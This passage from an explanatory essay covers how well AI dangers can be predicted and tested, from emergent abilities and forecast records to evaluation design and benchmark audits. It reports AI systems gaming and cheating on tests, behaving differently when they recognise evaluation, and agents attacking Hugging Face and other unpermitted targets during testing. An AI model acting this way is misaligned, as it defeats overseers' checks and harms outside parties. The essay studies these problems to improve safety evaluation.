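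The incident counts against the claim that risks arise mainly from deployment, because the agents harmed another company while their developer was still testing them. Narayanan and Kapoor could treat testing as deployment, but slow adoption by hospitals and banks would then offer no protection, because developers test new models as fast as they build them. Still, people discovered what had happened, and the damage was limited enough that they could learn from it.

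In a 2026 interview with Yascha Mounk, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan still expected the economic transformation to take decades. But his main qualification has become more prominent. A footnote in the 2025 guide said that the whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if AI achieved recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their own successors. In his July 2026 conference talk, AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?*, he said the framework holds "unless and until" such a break occurs. He told the audience to take the possibility seriously, though he denied that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

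### Safety science as the source of knowledge

The alternative is to find the danger before the technology is widely used. The best-known version of this argument is *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) by Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, a leading AI company. Amodei wrote that the public is right to be alarmed that developers do not understand how their own models work. In his view, this ignorance causes many of AI's risks and makes evidence for them scarce. If a model were deceiving its developers, its answers would not reliably reveal it, so researchers are left with theoretical arguments that some people find compelling and others laughable.

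Amodei hopes for something like a medical scan that would show whether a model tends to lie or seek power, and where its safeguards are weak. Developers would use the scan to find a fault, retrain the model and scan it again. He warns against training a model directly on the scan's results, because the model might learn to pass the scan while keeping its faults, and the scan would no longer be an independent check. Recent success in tracing some of the steps between a model's input and its answer had made him more confident. Anthropic aims for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, and he would bet strongly on a mature scan that works even for very advanced AI within five to ten years.

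Apollo Research's *We Need A ‘Science of Evals’* (2024) argued that testing needed a similar effort. Apollo, which studies deception by AI models, described evaluations at the time as more of an art than a science. It cited research in which small changes to the format of a question moved a model's score by up to 76 percentage points. It used aviation as an example of how a field matures. Early pioneers mainly tried to get planes to fly reliably, companies and governments began to agree on basic standards between about 1920 and 1950, and statistical analysis supported those standards after about 1960. With a mature science of evaluations, testers could say how much of a model's possible input a test had covered, and how well results for current models predict results for the next ones. They might even be able to guarantee that a particular bad outcome happens less than once in 10,000 normal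 uses. Aviation took about half a century to mature, which is a discouraging precedent if reliable evaluations are needed soon.

The broadest current programme comes from Casper and Mindermann (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, written after a conference that May with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Its priorities include:

- tests that still work when a model recognises them and may hide what it can do
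- studies of how much a model helps a would-be attacker, with practical thresholds for unacceptable risk
- tests of what people could do with a published model if they deliberately retrained it for harm
- ways to check safety work that developers have handed over to other AI systems.

These are open problems, so the document is good evidence that experts agree about what is missing but much weaker evidence that they will find it soon.

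The programme will succeed only if its methods work on models that can disguise their behaviour, enough of its results remain valid for the next generation of models, and developers act on those results. Casper and Mindermann report that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that better methods will not be enough without stronger incentives to use them. They consider the science fairly mature for sexual images of children and other image-based abuse, and blame the remaining problems there mainly on poor standardisation and slow adoption.

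### The answer to the problem of speed

Critics of the programme can point out that Amodei thought AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027. If the mature scan takes five to ten years from April 2025, it will arrive between 2030 and 2035, three to nine years after those dates.

Amodei answered that progress in interpretability is gradual, so each advance helps even if the scan is incomplete. He suggested that companies and universities could put more people on the work and that governments could require developers to disclose their safety practices. He also wanted export controls on advanced chips to give democracies a one- or two-year lead over China, part of which they could use to catch up in interpretability. Even a two-year delay would not close a gap of three years or more, so his argument relies heavily on partial results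 and on the 2027 goal.

The lead may also be shorter than he hoped. Narayanan and Kapoor think publicly available models are only a few months behind the best ones, and Casper and Mindermann estimate 3 to 12 months for models with public weights. This gap limits how long any company can keep a dangerous ability out of circulation by delaying release, though it is different from the gap between the United States and China.

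Companies have a commercial reason to solve the problem. Casper and Mindermann say doubts about the reliability and security of AI agents are among the main obstacles to their adoption. Amodei adds that lenders can't legally use opaque models to assess mortgages, because they must be able to explain their decisions. Solving the problem would therefore remove some of the obstacles that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on to keep adoption slow. Removing them would be dangerous only if people trusted the new methods more than they should.

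By 2026 the people in this group were also putting more weight on other measures. Amodei had written in 2025 that nobody could stop the progress of AI, and that slowing it even among companies in democracies would be like trying to stop a freight train with your toe. He thought truly compelling evidence of danger might make a slowdown barely possible, and that interpretability was the most likely source of that evidence. In September 2026 he called on the industry to "pace the frontier", which Kapoor and Narayanan link to the concern that safety work is not keeping up. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination within the industry and global cooperation. By then public concern had increased because of incidents in which people could see what agents did without reading their internals. In 2025 Amodei had described models that cheated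 on tests as more degenerate than dangerous, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were also trying to find out how a test worked.

Casper and Mindermann added societal resilience as a fourth main area of research, alongside risk assessment, developing trustworthy systems and control after deployment, because a growing number of incidents showed that prevention was not enough. In July 2026 Apollo called for outside organisations to assess model training runs. They all still support the science, but are asking for more time and for protection in case it fails.

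### The points in dispute

The pessimists of the previous section, the supporters of learning from use and the supporters of safety science disagree on five matters of fact.

| Question | Knowledge will never suffice | People will learn from use | Safety science will supply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can anyone predict dangerous abilities? | New models bring abilities that nobody foresaw | Abilities are easier to predict than social effects, and governments can react to those | Results for current models could come to predict later ones |
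| What can tests show? | They cannot prove that an ability is absent, and models recognise them | Performance in real use matters more than scores | Better methods could attach reliable numbers to the results |
| Can researchers read models? | The most capable systems may be beyond human understanding | Reading them helps to detect deception, but most defences lie elsewhere | A scan could provide an independent check |
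| Is the science fast enough? | Findings expire as developers replace models | The speed of adoption matters more than the speed of model development | It could be, with more research and some extra time |
| How entrenched is AI? | Dependence will soon make control too expensive | Consequential uses spread slowly, and regulators catch up | AI will become central to the economy, so understanding must come first |

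Some findings would weaken more than one position. For example, if models can reliably hide dangerous behaviour, neither laboratory tests nor a cautious start with minor tasks will reveal it. Rapid adoption in hospitals, banks and power grids would most directly weaken the case for learning from use, but it would also leave less time for safety research. By contrast, reliable forecasts of dangerous abilities would let governments prepare for a model before its developer built it.

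## Whether dangerous capabilities can be predicted

If a government knew a year in advance that the next model would be able to run a cyberattack on its own, it could have a rule ready before the model existed. Developers can already forecast a model's average prediction error, but whether they can forecast specific abilities is disputed. The dispute began with the claim that some abilities appear without warning.

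### The debate of 2022 and 2023

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. As training computation increases, models' scores stay close to random guessing up to some threshold and then climb well above it. For example, smaller versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored almost nothing on a set of arithmetic problems, and GPT-3 began to solve them at 13 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Google's LaMDA began to solve them at 68 billion.

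Even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected that the model's design was the cause and suggested training a different kind of model. Google's PaLM later did better than chance with much the same design and about eight times as much training computation. Experts can mistake a problem of scale for one of design, so a model's failure at one size is weak evidence that a larger model will also fail.

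Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that most of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Many tests give credit only if the whole answer is right. If a model gets each digit of a five-digit sum right with probability *p*, it gets the whole sum right with probability of about *p*⁵. This probability stays near zero for a long time and then rises quickly, even if *p* improves steadily.

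"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" (2023) rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by measuring how far each answer was from the correct one, and the sudden jump in accuracy between smaller and larger models became a steady improvement. With more test questions, even the small models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, over 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two all-or-nothing scores.

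Wei and his co-authors had already warned that exact matching could disguise gradual gains, and they found that a smoother measure improved while the test scores were still flat. But the smoother measure did not let them predict the model size at which the scores would start to rise.

### A task of thirty steps

An all-or-nothing score is often the right way to measure harm, though it may be a poor way to study how a model learns. An attacker who completes 29 of the 30 steps of a break-in may have stolen nothing. Suppose a model has the same chance of success at each of 30 independent steps, and a single failure ends the attempt.

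| Success at each step | Success at all 30 steps | Chance that ten attempts all fail |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4% | 65% |
| 95% | 21% | 9% |
| 99% | 74% | almost zero |

Even if the improvement from 90 to 99 percent is as smooth as Schaeffer and his co-authors expect, models go from rarely succeeding to succeeding three times in four. A tester who gave the weakest of these models ten attempts would probably see it fail every time and might conclude that it lacked the ability.

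A forecaster who measured a model's success rate on each step of a 30-step task could predict how often it would finish the task, but small errors in the per-step rates would compound. If the forecast were 97 percent per step and the true rate 99, the forecaster would expect the model to finish 40 percent of the time instead of 74. Real steps also differ in difficulty. If the model cannot do one of them, its success rate on the whole task stays at zero, and progress on the other 29 does not show when that will change.

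The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests frontier models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three of ten. If all the steps were equally hard and independent, the models' success rates per step would be about 98.4 and 96.3 percent. A gap of about two points per step would then double the number of successful attacks, though with only ten attempts each, luck may explain some of the difference.

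### Jumps that better scoring does not remove

Later research found that the scoring method explains some of the jumps but not all. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) examined saved copies of models from different stages of training. On two sets of exam questions, even the continuous scores improved sharply once the model's prediction error fell below a certain level.

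Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) suggested in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* why capabilities can seem to appear suddenly as models grow. They trained small models hundreds of times and changed only the random seed, which determines the numbers a model starts with. The task was to add numbers longer than any in the training data. At many model sizes the runs fell into two groups, those that had learned to do this and those that had not. The share of successful runs rose gradually with model size, but a researcher who trained one model at each size could see a sudden leap in ability.

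They found the same split in a language model with half a billion parameters, after partly resetting it 80 times and retraining it on a mixture of news and exam questions. A version three times as large learned the exam format every time. The runs still fell into two groups when scored on a continuous scale, which counts against the view that better scoring makes every ability predictable. The result also counts against the account given by Wei and his co-authors, because an ability need not be tied to a particular model size.

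In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause inside the models, following ten training runs at each of five sizes, up to 410 million parameters. Some of the smaller models never learned to continue a repeated sequence, while all those at the two largest sizes did, at different points in training. The ability appeared when parts of the model's attention, the mechanism that selects which earlier words to use, settled into the right pattern. When the researchers copied those patterns into a version of the same model from earlier in training, it could largely do the task it had not yet learned.

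Training a frontier model many times would cost too much, so its developer sees only one of the possible results. Larger models fail less often at any given task, which suggests that chance matters most for abilities at the limit of what a model can learn. These are also the abilities that a regulator would most want to know about.

An internal change of this kind could serve as a warning. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 small models with identical settings. The time at which one attention component formed predicted almost perfectly the order in which the models learned to copy patterns, and the median warning came about 15 percent of the training run in advance. In a test with an artificial language designed to mislead the method, that signal alone gave a false alarm in all ten runs where the ability could not develop, while a stricter rule gave no false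 alarms.

In a 100-day training run, 15 percent would be about two weeks, and only the developer would see the signal. Howe limits the claim to small models and to named abilities whose internal precursors researchers already know. It therefore doesn't cover cases where a model turns out to have an ability that nobody specifically trained it for, because researchers can't watch for the precursor of an ability they haven't thought of. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) treats this kind of emergence separately from sudden jumps.

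### The record of forecasts

Overall progress is easier to forecast. The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many standard tests, or benchmarks, into its Capabilities Index. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch estimated that the top score was rising by about 15 points a year, and its data insight of September 2026 gives 14 points a year since September 2024. But the index rose about 90 percent faster after April 2024 than before, so a forecast that extended the earlier trend would have predicted only about half the progress that followed.

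Forecasts for single benchmarks have been less accurate. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) used release dates to predict how highly people would rate future models' answers, then used those ratings to predict test scores. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives the median forecasts for 2025 from 421 survey participants. The table compares both sets of forecasts with the best results by the end of that year.

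| Benchmark | Statistical forecast for January 2026 | Median of 421 forecasters | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human expert = 1) | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | none | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | none | 40% | 40.7% |

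Both forecasts were too high for software repair, possibly in part because of flaws in the benchmark. Epoch's *SWE-bench Verified* page of September 2026 describes an OpenAI audit of 138 problems that models often failed. The audit found that at least 59.4 percent of them, about a sixth of the whole benchmark, had tests that reject correct solutions.

Both predictions were too low on Cybench, the benchmark that comes closest to measuring a dangerous ability, by 16 and 20 points. Epoch's article suggests that some people expected companies to hide high cybersecurity scores to avoid scrutiny. Pimpale and his co-authors expected models to match human experts on RE-Bench around December 2026, with a 95 percent range from August 2025 to May 2033. The true date fell inside that range, but a range of almost eight years is little help to anyone planning a rule.

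The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings during 2025. The median forecaster gave a 60 percent chance that the rating for cybersecurity would go up, 65 percent for models acting autonomously, and 30 percent for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three went up. The Brier score, a common measure of forecasting accuracy, squares the gap between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower is better. These three forecasts average 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50 percent.

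Three questions are far too few to judge forecasters by, and the ratings are a company's judgement of its own products. But the respondents underestimated the biological risk even though half of them expected AI to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030.

Another panel made a larger error. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted that the best model would solve 14 percent of the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, in 2026, and 33 percent by the end of 2030. After the survey closed on 20 December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent. A reader of the article pointed out that there were only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five where the previous leaders had each solved one. Four more problems were enough to reach the forecast for the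 end of 2030, so the error reflects the small size of the test as much as the experts' judgment.

Scores jumped much more on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive environments that people can always solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, it reported a score of 0.5 percent for the best frontier model. On 3 September it reported 62.7 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with its standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test. Epoch's index rose by 17 points between August 2025 and September 2026, close to its usual pace, so a regulator who watched only the index would have seen nothing unusual.

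The trend in AI cyber capabilities has been unstable. AISI estimates how long a skilled person would need for the longest cyber tasks that models can complete alone. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that it estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends, and AISI does not know whether they mark the start of a faster one. Models would take 24 months to manage tasks eight times as long as today's at the first rate, and about 14 months at the second.

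Forecasters sometimes overestimate AI. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, admits that it overestimated how much AI was speeding up programmers in early 2025. The respondents in Epoch's article greatly overestimated public concern about technology, but underestimated the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI by almost half. These errors support Narayanan and Kapoor's view that technical progress is easier to forecast than its effects on society, though the technical forecasts were least reliable for some of the most dangerous abilities.

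### Gains after release

All these forecasts assign one score to a model, but what a model can do also depends on the software around it, called *scaffolding*. Scaffolding can give the model tools, divide up its work and have it check the results. In the 30-step example, suppose that scaffolding lets the model notice each failed step and retry it once. If the second attempt is independent of the first, the success rate per step rises from 90 to 99 percent, and the chance of completing the task rises from 4 to 74 percent, with no change to the model itself.

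Actual gains from better scaffolding can be large too. Pimpale and colleagues got about 33 percent on SWE-bench Verified from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with simple scaffolding, while the best public scaffolding for the same model reached 62.2 percent. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on ARC-AGI-3 and, on the same day, 99.9 percent with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context.

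*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) found that a search tool improved all eight tested models' forecasts of the news and brought the best models level with the market consensus. *AI forecasting in 2026* estimates that, in one tournament for forecasting programs, good scaffolding improved results about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models. If other tasks are similar, a government that tests a model without scaffolding may underestimate what more skilled users can do with it by most of a year of progress.

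Longer reasoning has a similar effect. Bengio and colleagues describe models that suddenly became better at adding large numbers when prompted to work step by step. In the experiments that Wei and his co-authors collected, asking for intermediate steps helped only models with roughly 100 billion parameters. People can therefore discover an ability in a model already in use. Developers now train models to reason at length, and users can buy more computing power for each answer. Pimpale and his co-authors left this out of their forecasts, which they warned might be too low.

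Developers also keep training models after the first version. Security Boulevard's *Beyond Moore's Law* (2026) reports AISI's finding that a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated attack on an industrial control system, a test its predecessor had failed. A government that reviews a model only when it gets a new name would miss such a change. If a developer has published the weights, other people can keep improving the scaffolding indefinitely.

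### What a regulator can forecast

A regulator can forecast overall progress about a year ahead well enough to plan budgets, staff and testing. For a named ability with a good benchmark, it can also estimate roughly when models will reach a given level. The 2025 forecasts suggest that predictions can be off by up to 20 points after a year, and that they were too optimistic about safety in cybersecurity and biology. The regulator can partly correct for this by preparing for the early end of the range. With AISI's two trends, that would have meant having a rule ready in 14 months instead of 24, and even that may have been too slow.

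Uncertainty about the rate of progress matters much more in forecasts two years ahead. The tasks AI can complete would become eight times as long at AISI's slower rate and 34 times as long at the faster one. Bengio and colleagues consider four scenarios plausible for 2030, ranging from a halt in progress to systems that match people at most mental work. No method exists for forecasting abilities that nobody has yet identified.

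This is more than people knew about the car in 1908. A government can prepare for automated cyberattacks without knowing the month they will become possible. The pessimists' premise that nobody can foresee serious harms is therefore too strong for dangers people have already identified, though it remains plausible for unidentified ones.

A better record of forecasts could settle much of the dispute. Most existing forecasts concern general benchmarks. Forecasters would need to publish probabilities for a fixed list of dangerous abilities, such as completing AISI's 32-step attack in at least half of attempts, 6, 12 and 24 months ahead. They would also need to specify the tools and computing power the model may use, because these can change the result as much as a new model does. Testers would record success at each step as well as on the whole task, to show whether smooth progress on the steps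 gives warning of a jump in success on the whole task. An independent body would then count false alarms as well as misses, and list every serious ability that no one had asked about.

Governments would have about a year's notice of most dangers if events that forecasters gave a 70 percent chance a year ahead happened about 70 percent of the time, and if few dangers arose that nobody had forecast. Better-calibrated forecasts would help much less if the worst abilities kept being ones that nobody had forecast. About fifty forecasts at 70 percent would usually be enough to distinguish a forecaster who is right that often from one who is right half the time. In practice it would take more, because competing models tend to gain the same abilities at about the same time, and forecasts that come true together are weaker evidence than the same number coming true separately.

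## What tests of a model can establish

Developers and governments use evaluations to find out what a particular model can do once it exists, which regulators cannot learn from even a good forecast. Evaluation designers start with a harm they want to prevent and have to replace it with something they can safely run and score before anyone can make a decision about the model. Each replacement can introduce an error.

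### From a threat to a decision

Testers who want to know whether criminals could use a model to break into a power company cannot let it attack a real one. They instead choose a *proxy task*, which is similar but harmless, such as the simulated 32-step attack that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses. They then try to draw out the model's full ability with good prompts, tools and repeated attempts, a step called *elicitation*. Finally, they score the attempts and compare the result with a threshold.

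Critical is the higher of two cybersecurity thresholds in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026), a model reaches Critical if, given tools, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems with no human involved, or if it can plan and carry out a new attack on such a target given only a high-level goal. The rules then call for OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard.

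| Step | Example | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Criminals use the model to break into a power company | The harm comes from a source the testers did not consider |
| Proxy task | An attack on a simulated network | The simulation leaves out whatever makes the real attack hard, or easy |
| Elicitation | Good prompts, extra tools, many attempts | Attackers get more out of the model than the testers did |
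| Score | Share of attempts that succeed | The scoring rejects correct work or accepts cheating |
| Threshold | An attack from start to finish without human help | The wording leaves room for argument, or the bar is too high |
| Decision | A halt until safeguards are ready | The company releases the model anyway |

The Hugging Face attack of July 2026 shows how testers can overlook a threat, since the harm came from the evaluation itself. The testing procedure excluded the safeguards that OpenAI applies to its released products, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Switching safeguards off makes sense when testers want to see everything a model can do, but it also makes the test more dangerous.

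OpenAI has since cut its training systems off from the live internet (OpenAI, *Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026). An isolated environment is safer but looks less like the real world, so a model may more easily recognise it as a test.

Applying thresholds also requires judgement. Axios reports that GPT-6 Astra found and combined two previously unknown flaws in real software during OpenAI's testing. This is direct evidence of a dangerous ability, but two flaws are not the "many" systems that the Critical threshold refers to. Someone at the company had to decide whether this and the other results met that threshold.

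### Why a pass is weaker evidence than a fail

A model *fails* a safety test if the testers find the dangerous ability or behaviour they looked for, and *passes* if they do not. A fail shows at least that the model can do what the testers looked for, such as complete an attack. A pass may mean that the model lacks the ability or behaviour, or only that the testers used poor prompts, made too few attempts or set a task that this model happens to do badly.

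Suppose a government thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a model is dangerous. Its test flags 70 percent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5 percent of harmless ones. If the test flags the model, the chance that the model is dangerous rises to 93 percent. If it doesn't, the chance falls only to 24 percent.

Now suppose that dangerous models recognise the test half the time and behave well when they do, so the test catches only 35 percent of them. A model that fails still has an 88 percent chance of being dangerous, but one that passes has a 41 percent chance, not much lower than before the test.

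If a test caught 99 percent of dangerous models, a pass would cut the chance that a model is dangerous to about 1 percent. The value of a pass therefore depends on the test's detection rate, which testers can measure only if they have models they already know to be dangerous.

A failed test can also mislead. The model may have seen the answers during training, or the proxy task may be much easier than the real crime. A failed test shows that the model can do the test task, but the testers still have to show that this ability would help someone cause harm.

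### The rule of three

Passing a behaviour test usually means that the testers ran the model many times and saw no misbehaviour. If a model misbehaves with probability *p* in each independent trial, the chance of seeing none in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest misbehaviour rate compatible with that result, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5 percent. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, that value is close to 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

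After 100 trials without a failure, a model's true failure rate could still be as high as 3 percent, and after 1,000 it could be 0.3 percent. Testers who want to show that a model fails less than once in 100,000 uses need about 300,000 trials without a failure, or about 470,000 if they see one failure. Apollo Research hoped for a guarantee of fewer than one bad outcome in 10,000 normal uses, which would take 30,000 trials without a failure. Even a rate of 1 in 100,000 is high for a popular product, because a model that handled 100 million requests a day would fail 1,000 times a day.

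After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task attacks targets it doesn't have permission to attack. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without production safeguards, did so 48 percent of the time and GPT-6 Astra 0 percent. The difference is too large to be luck in any test of reasonable size. But Astra's true rate could still be nearly 6 percent if the test had 50 trials, or 0.3 percent if it had 1,000. The test also covers a kind of failure that OpenAI already knew about when it trained Astra.

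Running many trials is practical when each one is short. If each trial took ten minutes, 300,000 trials would take 50,000 hours, or about two days on 1,000 machines. OpenAI has also simulated how Astra would behave on tens of thousands of cases from its internal coding work. But even 50,000 cases without a failure would only lower the upper limit on the failure rate to about 1 in 17,000.

The formula also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Running the same 100 prompts 3,000 times each reveals little about how the model responds to other prompts. Attackers search for a prompt that works and then use it repeatedly, so a low average failure rate offers little protection against them.

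### METR's three results for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026 the research organisation METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different results from the same set of attempts. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task it completes half the time, based on how many hours a skilled person would need. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day.

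METR (2026) counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a strategy that the task forbids. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. The model's measured time horizon therefore depended on how METR treated those attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
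| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

The upper end of the middle range is more than five years of full-time work. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. Counting those attempts as failures assumes that the model could not have succeeded without cheating, which nobody knows.

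How testers should treat cheating depends on what they want to know. If they are measuring how well a model writes software, cheating should not count as success. If they are worried about an AI system that breaks rules to reach a goal, the cheating rate is the most important result, and the time horizon hardly matters.

METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This is reasonable, but the conclusion came mostly from evidence other than METR's own test, and the trend has already sped up once without warning.

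METR's earlier evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max gave a much clearer result. METR estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes, and judged the model a low-risk improvement on its predecessor. Any value in that range supported the same decision. For GPT-5.6 Sol, a reader could call the model ordinary or a huge advance, depending on which treatment of cheating they accepted.

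### Two flawed coding benchmarks

Scoring can go wrong even when no one cheats. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software repairs, was already a corrected version of an older test. OpenAI put it together in 2024, with three experts independently reviewing each problem. A model gets the code and a description of a fault, and its proposed repair passes only if it satisfies every hidden check.

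OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the company's later audit still found faults in about a sixth of the benchmark. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 runs. In 35.5 percent of these problems, the tests required details that the description never mentioned, such as the name of a new function. In another 18.8 percent, they checked for features that nobody had asked for.

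If all the faulty problems were impossible, the best honest score would be about 84 percent. The top score had risen from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months, so progress may have seemed to slow partly because models were approaching the test's limit.

OpenAI also found that the benchmark, which understated some abilities, overstated others. The problems come from public software projects, which developers use as training data. OpenAI used one of its models to question three others, including one from Anthropic and one from Google, and each could reproduce from memory parts of some problems or their official solutions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible.

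OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too. The best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of them broken, or 27.4 percent of the benchmark, and human engineers judged 249 broken, or 34.1 percent.

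If about 30 percent of the tasks in an AI coding test were impossible, no model could honestly score 80.3 percent. But some of the broken tasks were too easy, because their checks accepted incomplete repairs. Human reviewers named this as the main fault in 9.4 percent of the test. Some high scores also did not reflect skill. Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the test after finding that some models copied existing solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the test.

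These audits are partly reassuring, because OpenAI found and published the faults and AI models now make such checks cheaper. But both benchmarks were in wide use before anyone audited them, and OpenAI uses coding scores to track capabilities under its Preparedness Framework. Tests of dangerous abilities usually get less outside scrutiny, because publishing the tasks could help attackers and would let the answers leak into training data.

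### Novices in a biology laboratory

In biology, a proxy task can be far from the harm it represents. Leading models outperform experts on written tests of laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting, which has raised fears that they could help beginners make dangerous viruses. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with people in a real laboratory.

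Researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the procedure for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned them to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet without AI, and the other 77 could use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each participant was in.

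Four of the 77 people in the AI group completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 in the internet group, who worked without AI. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95 percent range from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI may have cut success to about a quarter or multiplied it by more than two and a half. Hong and colleagues had expected 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to succeed. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. By a rough calculation, raising that chance to 90 percent would have required more than 400 people in each group.

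The less strict measures favoured AI. In the AI group, 68.8 percent grew cells successfully, against 55.3 percent in the other group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in one model and estimated a 1.4-fold improvement on a typical task, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62, but they chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished.

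The trial is good evidence that chatbots of mid-2025 did not turn most beginners into competent virologists. Even at the top of the range, only about 17 percent would have finished. But the trial cannot rule out that chatbots doubled the success rate, which could matter a lot if many people were trying. Participants found YouTube more useful than any single AI model. In the AI group, 40 percent never uploaded an image to a model, so more skilled users might have got more help.

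The models tested are also out of date. Most of the trial took place before GPT-5 came out, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case for newer models or for systems with better tools. By the time they published in February 2026, developers had released several new generations. When a trial takes eight weeks to run and several months to analyse, people are usually using newer models by the time the results appear.

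The *evaluation gap* is researchers' term for the difference between how a model does in tests and what it does in the world. Here the written tests indicated more danger than the trial found, but a test that leaves out the tools and patience of a real attacker would indicate less danger than there is.

### Models that recognise a test

A model with *evaluation awareness* recognises that someone is testing it. In 2025 Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that evaluation awareness had risen from 2 to 20.6 percent over a single training run. The model was also becoming more capable during that run, so the models that most need testing may also be the hardest to test.

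If a model recognises only some tests, the effect on its score could be small. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 percent of normal uses but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 20.6 percent of tests, testers will see it misbehave 7.9 percent of the time, which is close enough to the true rate for them to notice the problem. If it recognises 90 percent, they will see it misbehave 1 percent of the time. Testers mostly find out whether a model recognises tests by reading the reasoning it writes, so they will undercount if a model recognises some tests without writing this down.

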